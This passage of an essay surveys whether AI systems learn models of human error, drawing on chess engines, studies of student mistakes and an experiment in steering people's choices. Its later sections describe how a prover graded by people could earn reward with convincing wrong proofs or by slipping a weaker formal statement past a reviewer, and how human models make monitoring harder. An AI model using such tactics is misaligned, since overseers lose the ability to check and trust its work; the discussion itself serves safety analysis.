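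Some of these models learn the habits of one person. According to *Matilda*, adapting Maia to an individual used to take at least 5,000 of that person's games, but a newer method needs only about 20. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes this method, Maia4All, which starts from models of other players with many recorded games and adjusts to the new player. A model of one person's errors is more useful than an average over a rating band, both for teaching that person and for fooling them.

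The most relevant result for provers comes from GPT-3.5, a general language model that wasn't designed for chess. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues gave it the moves of each game as text and asked it to continue. It matched 53.7% of human moves, more than Maia did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-3.5 is a much larger network and its training text may have included a great many recorded games. Provers that start as general language models may have picked up human habits from their training text in the same way.

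### From chess moves to proof steps

Knowledge of chess alone is enough to predict much of where people err, but data from human games greatly improves predictions of which move a player of a given level will make, especially when that move is a mistake. The same may not hold for proofs, because these results depend on features of chess that mathematics mostly lacks.

People and chess engines choose from the same short list of legal moves, but a Lean proof has no such list because a tactic can take any formula as an argument, so there is no $n$ to divide by. Nearly all randomly generated tactics would fail on any interesting problem, so a ratio based on them would be close to one for both easy and hard problems. Contestants also don't write in tactics, and one line of a proof on paper may correspond to fifty lines of Lean.

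Some proof steps are blunders in the sense that Anderson and colleagues use. Suppose the goal is to prove $x^2+1>x$ for every real number $x$. A prover might try to prove $x^2\ge x$ instead, since that would be enough. But $x^2\ge x$ is false for $x=\tfrac12$, so the prover has replaced a provable goal with an unprovable one.

Other dead ends leave the goal true but no closer to a proof. A tablebase can't identify these, because it labels positions only by their outcome, and every provable goal would get the same label. A complete tablebase for mathematics is also impossible, because no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Unlike a chess player, a prover can return to an earlier goal and try something else, so a bad step usually only wastes computation.

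Mistakes in chess and in maths competitions may also differ in kind. Most of the chess evidence comes from fast games, in which many blunders are probably oversights. A contestant who has hours for three problems and still believes that Turbo needs eleven attempts has made a different sort of error. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues point out that online records contain relatively few slow games, which makes careful human play harder to model even in chess.

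A rough equivalent of blunder potential is still possible. One could have a prover propose 100 different first steps for a problem, then give it a fixed amount of computation to finish the proof from each. The measure would be

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\text{proposed steps from which it finds no proof}}{\text{proposed steps}}.$$

Unlike $\beta$, this number depends on the prover and the amount of computation, so a high value could mean that the problem has many dead ends or that the prover is weak. The equivalent of critical depth would be the smallest amount of computation at which the prover finds the first step of its eventual proof. Feng and colleagues suggest that their comparison of shallow and deep search could transfer to theorem proving, though they test it only on chess.

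The next step would be to calculate these measures for old contest problems and compare them with the share of contestants who failed. The measures would have to predict failure better than obvious clues such as proof length and the problem's place on the exam. One olympiad has only six problems, so the test would need many years of results or a larger contest.

A strong correlation could arise without the prover having learned anything about people, since a tablebase also predicts human blunders and contains only chess. Testing whether a prover learns something more from contest problems would again require a second prover, equally strong but trained on machine-made theorems. If the contest-trained prover's measures followed human failures more closely on problems new to both, it would have learned something from its training problems about what people find hard. If the two did equally well,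 the mathematics alone would be enough to explain the predictions.

To test which mistake people make on an olympiad problem, researchers would need the contestants' scripts, which are unpublished. Each problem has only about 600 scripts, while each version of Maia was trained on 12 million games.

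## Do models that solve mathematics predict students' errors?

School tests, unlike olympiads, provide a record of students' errors. For thousands of multiple-choice questions, testing organisations know what share of students chose each wrong option, and researchers can compare those shares with a model's answers. So far they have mostly tested general language models, which are trained on a huge amount of human text, so good predictions can't show that a model learned about people from mathematics. Poor predictions are more informative, because they show that human text and mathematical skill together aren't always enough to predict students' errors well.

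A model can make a common mistake without being able to predict that people make it. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, one model may answer that the ball costs ten cents and fail to identify this as a common mistake. Another may answer five cents and, when asked, predict that most people will say ten, and only this second model has an error model. The first model's mistakes could still help someone else predict people's mistakes, much as a teacher might try out a test on one typical student.

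### Making the same mistakes as students

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with students on 3,202 four-option questions from three assessment platforms. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them got it right. The models came from two open families, Qwen and Llama, and had from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

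The first comparison left out the right answer and tested whether a model gave more probability to the wrong options that more students had chosen. The second used only the questions the model got wrong and counted how often the model chose the students' most common wrong option.

| How the model answered | Correlation with students' wrong choices | Model errors that match the commonest student error |
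|---|---:|---:|
| Choosing a letter, with all options in view | 0.28–0.37 | 49–59% |
| Scoring the text of each answer separately | 0.13–0.18 | 39–44% |
| Guessing among the three wrong options | 0 | 33% |

The models make the same errors as students more often than chance would predict, but the match depends heavily on how they answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter is closer to what students do, since students compare the options side by side. Another possible reason for the closer match is that people wrote the options. A list of four answers gives clues to what the setter expected, as Sergei found when he tried to guess his way through an AMC paper, and a model that sees the whole list can use them. Scoring each answer separately removes those clues but adds noise, because the score depends partly on how ordinary the wording is. We therefore can't use the drop to work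 out how much of the match came from the list.

Neither version requires a model to think of a wrong answer. The setter has already done that.

Model size made surprisingly little difference to how often models' errors matched students'. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong, more than half, and chose the most common student error in 51.6% of those cases. The largest got only 435 wrong and did so in 59.3%. Even this small gain is hard to interpret, because the two figures cover different questions. The questions the largest model got wrong may have an especially tempting wrong option, which would make any model's errors match students' more often. Only 807 of the 3,202 questions are mathematics, and the correlations pool them with biology, physics, reading and other subjects.

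Language models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

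Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. This matters most for accurate models, which make few other errors. The rest could come from similar training text or from the questions themselves. When an easy slip leads to one of the wrong options, students, small models and large models may all choose it independently. Similarly, blunder potential in chess predicts human mistakes from the position alone.

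### Predicting which questions are hard

Test designers usually measure difficulty with item response theory. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, puts a student's ability $\beta$ and a question's difficulty $\delta$ on one scale, so a student with ability 1 answers a question of difficulty 2 correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta-\delta)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-2)}}\approx 0.27.$$

This is the same curve as the Codeforces rating formula, in different units. It has no term for which wrong answer a student gives, so a model could predict every problem's difficulty perfectly without being able to predict any common mistakes.

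In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the difficulty of 631 multiple-choice questions from the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests representative samples of students in grades 4, 8 and 12. The organisers publish the percentage of students who answered each question correctly. When the researchers asked language models to estimate this percentage directly, the estimates barely correlated with the published figures, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14 for the open models and at most 0.15 for GPT-4o.

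An indirect method worked far better. The researchers had a model answer each question 300 times, each time playing a student at one of four official achievement levels, and counted how many of these simulated students were right. The correlation with the real percentages reached 0.78 for the best single model in grade 12. Averaging three models from Google's Gemma family gave 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. These figures are probably a little high, because those three models were selected as the best performers. The average over all ten models, which avoids this selection, was still between 0.72 and 0.74.

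NAEP questions are public, and the models may have seen them in training. But a model that had memorised the published percentages should have been able to state them when asked, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole result. Giving the simulated students varied first names also improved the predictions. With Gemma-2-9b and a class of 50, the grade 4 correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.72. Acquaye and colleagues don't know why. The names may have brought in stereotypes or just made the prompts more varied.

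They also report that models worse at mathematics made better simulated students. The pattern is less tidy than that:

| Model | Questions solved | Correlation, grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9b | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8b | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4b | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The Gemma models were weaker at mathematics and simulated students better, but Llama-3-8b solved fewer questions than either Qwen model and simulated students worse than both. Gemma-3-27b solved 83% of the questions, more than Gemma-2-9b, and stayed above 0.70 in every grade. Something about the Gemma family other than weak mathematics may explain why its models simulate students better.

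The simulated classes were much less useful for predicting which mistakes students make, which a setter of distractors needs to know, than for estimating how many students will fail. Their most popular wrong option matched the real students' on only 31 to 47% of questions. The paper compares this with chance rates of 25% for four options and 20% for five, but those rates include the right answer among the possible guesses. Guessing among only the wrong options would succeed a third of the time with four options and a quarter of the time with five. By that standard, the worst models did barely better than guessing, if at all.

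### Why strong solvers are poor guides

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four sets of exam questions whose difficulty for people was known. The models saw each question with its correct answer and estimated how hard it was. The paper compared these estimates with human difficulty using rank correlation, which considers only the order of the questions. The average correlation was 0.41 for mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and 0.13 for questions from the US medical licensing exam.

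Asking directly isn't always hopeless. GPT-4o scored 0.55 on SAT mathematics but no more than 0.15 on NAEP. The SAT labels are only easy, medium or hard, which may be easier to predict than a percentage, and they may also have been in the training text.

The researchers also measured difficulty by treating the 21 models as students sitting the exam and fitting a Rasch model to their right and wrong answers. The resulting ordering of the questions had a correlation of 0.39 with human difficulty in SAT mathematics and 0.13 in medicine. This is about as good as the average model's explicit estimates and clearly worse only than the best ones, although Li and colleagues describe it as even worse than the explicit estimates.

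To explain the poor match, the study defines a savant rate, which is the share of the hardest third of questions for people that more than 90% of the models answer correctly. In medicine the savant rate was 70.4%, so if the hardest third contained 30 questions, nearly every model would find about 21 of them easy. The models' results group these 21 with the questions that everybody finds easy, and can't show which of them people find hardest. The savant rate for SAT mathematics was 32.2%, so the problem is smaller there, but it should grow as models improve.

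In Li and colleagues' study, strong solvers mostly didn't imitate weak ones when asked to. Telling a model to answer as a low-proficiency student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point; GPT-5 went from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics. The simulated NAEP students did get more questions wrong at the lower levels. One likely reason is that the NAEP prompts described what students at each level can do, while Li and colleagues deliberately left this to the model.

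One comparison in their results bears more directly on provers. R1-Qwen32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained further on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. It solved more of the SAT mathematics questions than the original (94.4% versus 91.9%), but its difficulty estimates got worse, with the correlation falling from 0.56 to 0.42. Training the model to solve problems may thus have unintentionally degraded what it had learned about people. However, this is only one pair of models, and the training used imitation of solutions rather than rewards for proofs. Qwen3-32B showed a smaller fall, from 0.52 to 0.48, when it reasoned step by step before estimating.

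The models' difficulty estimates were also a poor guide to their own mistakes. When a question that a model got wrong is compared with one it got right, the model had rated the first as harder only about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The estimates of what students find hard therefore don't simply reflect which questions the models get wrong themselves.

### Following a described misconception

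Unlike these studies, *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) told the model what the student misunderstands. It used 1,857 school mathematics questions for which teachers had written the wrong options and described the misconceptions behind many of them. Given a question, its options and one of these descriptions, the model had to choose the matching wrong answer.

| Model | Questions solved | Described mistakes reproduced |
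|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

Guessing among the wrong options would succeed a third of the time, so the two weaker models hardly managed the task. The better solvers were clearly better at producing errors here. This does not necessarily contradict the NAEP result, because the description of the misconception already told the models how students go wrong. The models still had to follow an unfamiliar rule to its conclusion, which takes mathematical skill.

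Ross and Andreas then trained the Llama model with a method called MISTAKE, which uses no examples of human errors. For example, the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27, the largest number minus the smallest. The model generates a wrong answer, such as 17, and a misconception that would explain it, such as believing that the range is the largest number. It then simulates a student with that misconception. If the simulated student also answers 17, the example gets extra weight in training. A vague misconception, such as not subtracting the smallest number from the largest, usually fails this check because it can lead to many answers.

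After training, the model reproduced 44.4% of the described mistakes, up from 40.8%. This is a gain of 3.6 percentage points; the paper's "9%" is the relative gain. The check itself had a larger effect, raising the share of the model's invented wrong answers that matched one the teachers had written from 22.6% to 37.1%. The same check raised GPT-4.1 from 44.7% to 49.0% without training, so it must have been sorting knowledge the model already had.

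These matches are with options that teachers wrote, not with the options students chose. A model could do well by imitating test writers, and teachers can be wrong about which mistakes their students make.

The paper's comparison lists the Llama model's solving accuracy only before training (69.4%), so it is unclear whether the trained version still solves as many questions.

### Training on wrong solutions

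*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly examines what models lose when they learn errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained three small models to make mistakes in linear equations, using program-generated data based on 16 types of equation and 20 misconceptions from earlier research on school algebra. One misconception is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so a student turns $3(x+2)=12$ into $3x+2=12$ and gets $x=\tfrac{10}{3}$ instead of 2.

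All three models could already solve at least 90% of the equations. When the researchers trained them on a single misconception, the models learned it but also began to make mistakes on other types of equation, including ones where the misconception doesn't apply. Adding correct solutions to the training data largely fixed this, and one correct example for every four wrong ones was often enough.

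Training on ten misconceptions at once did not cause this problem. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models learned to reproduce the errors, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. The researchers suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. There may also be a simpler explanation. With ten misconceptions, a model presumably has to use the prompt to determine which error to make, whereas with only one it can ignore the prompt and always make the same mistake.

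The most relevant result for provers is that when the training data contained only the wrong final answer, without the steps that led to it, the models reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. For some misconceptions, they did so less than 1% of the time. Wrong options in a multiple-choice contest are also final answers without steps, and so is a 4048 that a careless translator has put into a formal statement. If the result carries over, a prover would learn little from them about how people go wrong. Wrong submissions in programming contests are a richer source, because a program contains every step of the faulty method.

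This result may not carry over fully. The largest of the three models had eight billion parameters, and a more capable one might work out the missing steps itself. The data were also much cleaner than real students' work, in which misconceptions mix with slips and half-finished attempts. With 80 examples of each misconception, only one of the ten reached the researchers' target of 90%.

A model that produces a student's wrong answer may still abandon it at the first objection. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), Do, Sonkar and Sachan had seven language models play students who had just made a mistake. Take a student who answers 63 to $82-25$ because they subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A teacher might explain borrowing, which addresses the actual misconception, or might address a different one, or might say only that the answer is wrong.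 According to the researchers, a faithful simulated student should switch to 57 much more often after the first kind of feedback than after the others. They measure this with

$$\text{selective flip score}=F_T-\tfrac12\,(F_M+F_G),$$

where $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of cases in which the model switches to the right answer after targeted, misdirected and generic feedback.

For the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, these shares were 96%, 94% and 93% on arithmetic problems, so the score was close to zero. No model scored above 0.14 on any of the tests. The better a model was at solving the problems without help, the less the content of the feedback mattered. Several models, particularly the stronger ones, could write a convincing explanation of the mistake in the student's voice, but then dropped it as soon as anyone objected. They could evidently identify the error but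 had no tendency to persist in it.

Training on suitable dialogues raised the score by as much as 0.555, and much of the gain carried over to a different set of problems. Do and colleagues used another language model to write these dialogues, and they did not compare the simulated students with real ones. Real students might well behave differently from the ideal, since someone who has made a careless slip can often correct it after hearing only "try again". The score also doesn't measure whether a trained model still solves problems normally when it isn't asked to play a student.

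### Wrong answers to the snail and tile problems

School questions are easier than olympiad problems, and they can also lead to different kinds of mistakes. Many of the misconceptions in these studies are faulty rules that a student may apply repeatedly. A contestant who answers 4048 to the tile problem has extended a pattern too far. A model could learn every common error in school algebra and still not predict this one.

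When the tile problem was new, in 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI got it wrong, though each solved the other five problems. Epoch AI concluded that no language model had found the right answer, because none had received the single point that an unofficial marking scheme gave for a correct arrangement. The marks don't show whether the wrong answers were 4048, the tempting one. An OpenAI researcher claimed that the company's model at least knew it didn't have the right answer. If so, it may have considered 4048 without accepting it.

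The wrong solutions that researchers have published are more informative. The model that reordered the columns and assumed the tiles would stay intact made the same mistake as people, because that step reduces every arrangement to the diagonal one. A system with better tools can avoid this mistake but make a different one. The formula from Wu and colleagues' model implies an answer of 3037, which hardly any contestant would reach because collecting the misleading data takes a computer.

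The snail problem provides weaker evidence. Even if o4-mini-high left 3 off its list of guesses because it predicted a large answer, that doesn't show it predicted that people would expect one. Lemmata prompted it for likely answers, not likely mistakes.

These failures are old, and there is no good reason to assume that a system like the one that solved the whole 2026 olympiad would still fail on the snail or tile problem. But the answers, 3 and 2112, have been on the web since the contests, along with full solutions and descriptions of the traps, so a newer model that answers correctly may just have memorized the answer. A model that warns about 4048 may likewise be repeating what somebody like Low wrote after falling for it.

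## From predicting errors to exploiting them

A system can exploit a predictable human mistake only if its output reaches a person who can make the mistake and the mistake serves the system's objective. If the system learns by trial and error, it usually also needs feedback, from real people or a simulation of them, on whether the mistake occurred. Without this feedback, training can't favor a trick that works over one that fails.

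A prover rewarded only by a proof checker meets none of these conditions, since nobody reads its proofs during training and no reader's mistake could earn it a reward. It may get easy rewards when translators' mistakes make formal statements false, but this isn't exploitation, because the translators made those mistakes before the prover produced anything.

When people do read the output, it matters whether their judgments are used in training. If mathematicians study a prover's informal proofs without influencing its training, some wrong proofs will fool them, but training doesn't reward the prover for that. If their grades become the reward, all three conditions hold, since a wrong proof that a grader accepts gets the same reward as a correct one. Language models that learn from human ratings do sometimes get better at convincing people than at being right.

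A system that translates problems into Lean and then proves them could also exploit mistakes by the person who approves its translations. The checker guarantees the proof, but only the reviewer checks that the formal statement matches the original problem. For the tile problem, the system could state only that a smallest number of tiles exists, without saying what it is, which is far easier to prove. If the reviewer missed the difference, the system would earn its reward with almost no work. An error model would help with this only if it could predict how people misread Lean, and contest traps provide very little evidence of that.

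Even a system that meets every condition gains little from a reader's mistake when it can find a correct proof. The mistake becomes valuable when the system can't solve the problem. A close equivalent in chess is a strong engine starting from a position it should lose.

### Leela a knight down

In an odds game, the stronger side begins without one of its pieces. An engine that gives up a knight should lose to perfect play, so it depends on its opponent's mistakes. For a long time, grandmasters made too few for the engine to win. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four matches between 2020 and 2022 in which the engine Komodo started a knight down against a grandmaster. The grandmasters won all four, by 5–1, 6–3, 4–2 and 4–2.

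Ordinary engines are bad at this because they expect the best reply to every move. One contributor to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024) recalls Kaissa, an early Soviet program that gave up a rook to avoid a forced checkmate. The mate was hard to see, and a human opponent might well have missed it. Moving the king would have been the better choice against such an opponent, but Kaissa had no way to account for the chance of a mistake.

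Leela's developers first dealt with this through a setting called contempt, which is roughly the number of rating points by which Leela should assume it is stronger than its opponent. The network itself was an ordinary one that had learned by self-play. With contempt, Leela avoided exchanges and kept positions tense, and it often gave up further pawns to do so. Lc0, the volunteer project behind Leela, estimated its strength in early 2024 from its online games at knight odds:

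| Time for each player | Games | Estimated strength |
|---|---:|---|
| 5 minutes or more, plus 5 seconds a move | about 200 | 2630 |
| 3 to 5 minutes, plus 2 or 3 seconds a move | about 140 | 2700 |
| 1 minute, plus 1 second a move | 180 | 178 wins, 2 draws |

The ratings are the project's own estimates on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, where 2500 is grandmaster level. The project had few games against players above that level.

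David Navara, the top Czech grandmaster, gave this version a harder test in March 2024. According to *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024), he played through more than 250 of the bot's games beforehand and drew up five principles, including exchanging queens, keeping the position simple and watching the clock. He won the first two games easily, then cut his own thinking time to give Leela a better chance. He still won the match 7–3, and both of his losses came after that change.

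Leela with contempt exploited human mistakes with almost no human data. It had no record of how people go wrong, only an assumption about the opponent's strength, and it chose some moves because a weaker player was likely to go wrong after them. This was enough to beat most players, though people had adjusted the settings along the way. The Navara match suggests the approach was brittle, since a strong player who had studied the bot's habits and kept the game quiet gave it few chances.

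### Practice against imitation humans

Later in 2024 the team began to fine-tune networks for odds games. Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that in the training games Leela played with contempt and a knight down against an engine that emulated strong human play. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread started by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, team members add that the first engines used to imitate humans included versions of Maia, the network trained on human games, and that the team later made its own. A new odds network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games.

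The two sides never swapped colors in these games, so the network learned to play well a piece down with one color and to predict human-like moves with the other. Those predictions serve as an error model, which the search can use to look for moves that people are likely to answer badly. The training also provided feedback, since a trick that beat the imitation human led to a better result.

The fine-tuned version played an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, at 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14 games, drew two and lost two, whereas Komodo had won only three of 21 games in its last three grandmaster matches at the same speed. Slower games favor the human in odds chess, so Lenderman had an advantage that Navara had given up. But Navara had prepared very thoroughly, and two matches against different people are a weak basis for comparison.

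Several top players have tried since then, mostly at larger handicaps:

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura, by mid-2025 | queen | bullet (about a minute) | drawn match |
| Nakamura, by mid-2025 | knight | blitz (a few minutes) | won 14–2 |
| Nakamura, mid-2025 | rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | won 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
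| Jeffery Xiong, early 2026 | queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | lost 14–20 |

The scores for Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, come from Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In the last row, Leela played without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela played more than 400 games at that handicap and speed, most of them against international masters and grandmasters, and Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong came out ahead.

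The Jerusalem players, with an average rating of 2166, were much weaker than Nakamura or Xiong but had far more time. Leela performed at 2321 against them, according to Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. In blitz games against members of the world's top 50, also at rook odds, it performed at 2909. The quality of human play normally differs by about 500 points between blitz and slow chess. The gap here was nearly 600, so extra time seems to help people against Leela a little more than it improves their chess in general. Players in Jerusalem seldom lost to Leela through a single obvious blunder. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, while some players lost with 90 to 92%.

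### What the human data added

In early 2024, Leela played blitz at about 2700 without a knight. By late 2025, it played blitz at about 2900 without a rook, a larger handicap. Training against opponents that imitate humans contributed to this improvement, along with many other factors.

In an ordinary search, both simulated players improve the longer it runs, so the search eventually finds the refutation of its own trick and drops it. For a while, the team had to keep the search short for this reason. Since February 2025, an important change called search contempt has frozen the predictions for the opponent's moves, so that a longer search doesn't turn the imagined human into a better player. Kaufman calls the effect a major boost. The method still depends on human data, because the frozen predictions come from the network that practiced against imitation humans.

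Other changes had less to do with people. The team added tablebases and improved its opening book, Kaufman's home computer got a faster graphics card, and the queen-odds bot moved to a larger network. The rook-odds bot in Jerusalem still used a network from a year earlier, so its recent progress came from the search.

Fine-tuning also taught the network to play unfamiliar positions. According to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the ordinary network played badly when several pieces were missing, especially bishops, and seemed to evaluate some positions as if the bishops were still on the board. Practice would have corrected this even against an opponent that made no human mistakes. Kaufman adds that some good habits when giving odds work against any opponent. For example, a side that is behind by 9 to 8 is better off than one that is behind by 5 to 4, so it should avoid even exchanges.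 He says the odds bots are far better than normal engines at giving odds to human-like bots, and still clearly better, though probably by less, at giving odds to traditional engines.

The Lenderman match came before search contempt, so it is the best evidence of what fine-tuning does by itself. Isolating the effect of human data would require a second network, fine-tuned on the same number of odds games against a weakened engine that makes its own kinds of mistakes. Both networks would then play the same people, using the same search.

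### An experiment with recorded choices

A similar comparison exists outside chess. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. They first fitted a small neural network, with at most about ten units, to records of people doing a task normally. They then trained a second network, the adversary, against the first until it could steer the first network's choices in the desired direction. After that, they tested the adversary on real people.

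In the first task, people repeatedly choose between a left and a right square and see after each choice whether it earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary sets which squares will give a reward. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the session, and the goal is to make people choose one particular side as often as possible.

The adversary succeeds mostly by hiding rewards. It first rewards the target side until the person settles on it, then assigns rewards to the other side when the person is unlikely to look there. Some people try the other side once, get nothing and go straight back. For them, the adversary places a reward on the other side immediately after the failed attempt. By the end, it has assigned the same number of rewards to each side, but the person has seen far more of them on the target side.

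The model that imitated people was trained on data from 484 of them. The adversary then played 157 new people, who chose the target side 70% of the time, while one might expect 50% from equal rewards. The model had chosen the target side 76.4% of the time.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard artificial learner, using no human data. It steered that learner to the target 73.4% of the time, but managed only 58.1% against the imitation of people. Against that imitation, the adversary trained on human choices beat an even split by 26.4 percentage points, and the one trained without them beat it by 8.1. As with Leela, some exploitation was possible without human data, but much more with it. Both gains were measured against the imitation, so they may exaggerate the difference human data would make against real people.

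The other tasks had different payoffs. In one, people pressed a key at most signals but had to hold back at a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare signals and received no information about the person's responses. It still raised the average number of errors over 350 signals from 9.5 to 11.7, mainly by placing more of the rare signals late, when attention had faded. Evidently, an adversary can work without feedback during use if the simulation it trained on was good enough.

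The last task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to return. When the objective was to maximize the adversary's own money, it returned a lot at first, then less and less, and nothing in the last round. When the objective was an equal split, the same method produced an adversary that brought the two totals closer together. The method used the same records of people in both cases and changed only the objective.

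### Proofs that look right

These systems resemble a prover that people grade, not one that works with a proof checker. A contest trap could be useful to a prover that people grade, because it is a false step that hundreds of capable people have already found convincing, such as the reordering of columns in the tile problem.

Under the independent-audit argument, this could matter even if nothing in the system is aimed at deception. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking a powerful system to design a city's transit network. They first test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the system has no model of people, they argue, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good, because the system had no means of catering to the judges. If it does have such a model, its designs may be suited to winning the judges' approval as well as, or instead of, meeting the city's needs.

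Suppose a prover writes 100 proofs, 20 of them wrong, and a reader accepts every correct one. If the errors are unrelated to the reader's weaknesses, the reader might catch 18 of the 20, leaving two wrong proofs among the 82 accepted. If the errors are mostly steps that people find convincing, the reader might catch only six, leaving 14 wrong proofs among the 94 accepted, or about one in seven. The prover is equally accurate in both cases. A second reader would also help much less in the second case, because the errors the first reader missed are ones that people in general tend to miss.

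A prover can damage the check in this way even without a model of human error. If it learned from human proofs and makes the same mistakes as people, its errors will tend to be ones that readers are bad at catching. Studies of student errors have found many of these shared mistakes in language models.

Removing the grades from training doesn't fully solve the problem either. Developers will keep changing the system until they no longer find bad proofs, which favors systems whose errors they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than a reward that depends on human approval, because it acts far less often, and they expect it to do more harm when the system has a model of people.

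Formal proof is a strong defense here because what people find convincing has no influence on the checker. A person still has to read the statement, but in the tile problem that means a few definitions and one line instead of thousands of lines of proof.

### Would contest traps work on other people?

The contestants in this record are mostly young, highly trained and short of time, and they work in a narrow field. They are also trying to find a proof, while an overseer reads one, and the two tasks lead to different mistakes. Someone who, like Low, would guess the diagonal answer to the tile problem might still notice the gap in a written argument for it. Contest graders also normally have the correct answer. Traps would be more dangerous in research, where nobody knows the answer in advance, but there is no evidence that researchers who are reading carefully fall for contest traps.

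The evidence on transfer within a single task is mixed. An adversary trained on people did poorly against an artificial learner, steering it to the target only 55.2% of the time, and one trained on the artificial learner did poorly against people. Error models can therefore be quite specific to the learners they describe. In chess, the bot that played without its queen used a network trained for rook odds and still beat nearly everyone, but only the handicap was new. The game and the sort of opponent were the same. None of these studies tested whether a system trained on one activity could exploit people in another, which it would have to do for contest problems to pose a danger.

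People can also learn to resist being exploited. Navara prepared by studying the bot, and Xiong, who lost on his first day, credited his eventual success partly to the many fast games he played against the queen-odds bot. Reviewers of proofs can take a break, ask a colleague, or return to a suspicious step, whereas a chess player can't take back a move. But someone who has to approve hundreds of machine-written proofs a day would be under at least as much time pressure as an olympiad contestant, and might do no better than the blitz players.

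### Oversight as a source of human models

If models of people are dangerous, the obvious advice is to keep them out of systems that don't need them. Two years after the essay with Kumar, Garrabrant discussed this advice with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Shah's main objection is that it would rule out human oversight of how a system reasons, which he considers one of the best safety measures. A system that has to satisfy human overseers will probably learn something about them, but he thinks good oversight could reduce the risk by more than this knowledge adds.

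Shah initially thought that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on the source of its feedback. A physics system would learn little about people even if people trained it. Garrabrant replied that the overseers bring human detail into the training, however abstract the task. Shah came to accept a version of this. Feedback on results can be largely independent of people, but feedback on the reasoning behind them can't, because nobody has a precise, human-independent rule for judging reasoning. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he said he had made up the number. It would hardly make a difference for a system that works in sales.

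Provers trained with a proof checker get feedback almost entirely on results. This keeps people out of the reward, but it also means no one judges how the network arrives at its proofs, which worries Shah. He was also less reassured by a system's ignorance of people if the system was extremely capable. Such a system, if it had its own goals, might seek resources from the outside world and so have a reason to learn about people quickly, even if its training had left them out.

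Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had meanwhile become that they make a system harder to monitor. If a system should be thinking only about physics, an overseer can treat any reasoning about people as a warning sign. But if the system has to model people to do its job, the overseer must tell honest modelling from manipulation, and Garrabrant doubted that anyone could. Neither he nor Shah was confident that a system without human models would be useful enough to matter, and Shah thought the approach with oversight far more likely to work.

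Contest problems could make Garrabrant's warning sign harder to interpret. A prover trained on many traps may represent certain steps as unpromising, and a monitor would have to tell whether the network has learned that these steps fail or that people believe them. Only the second would be a reason for alarm, but the two will often occur together on contest problems.
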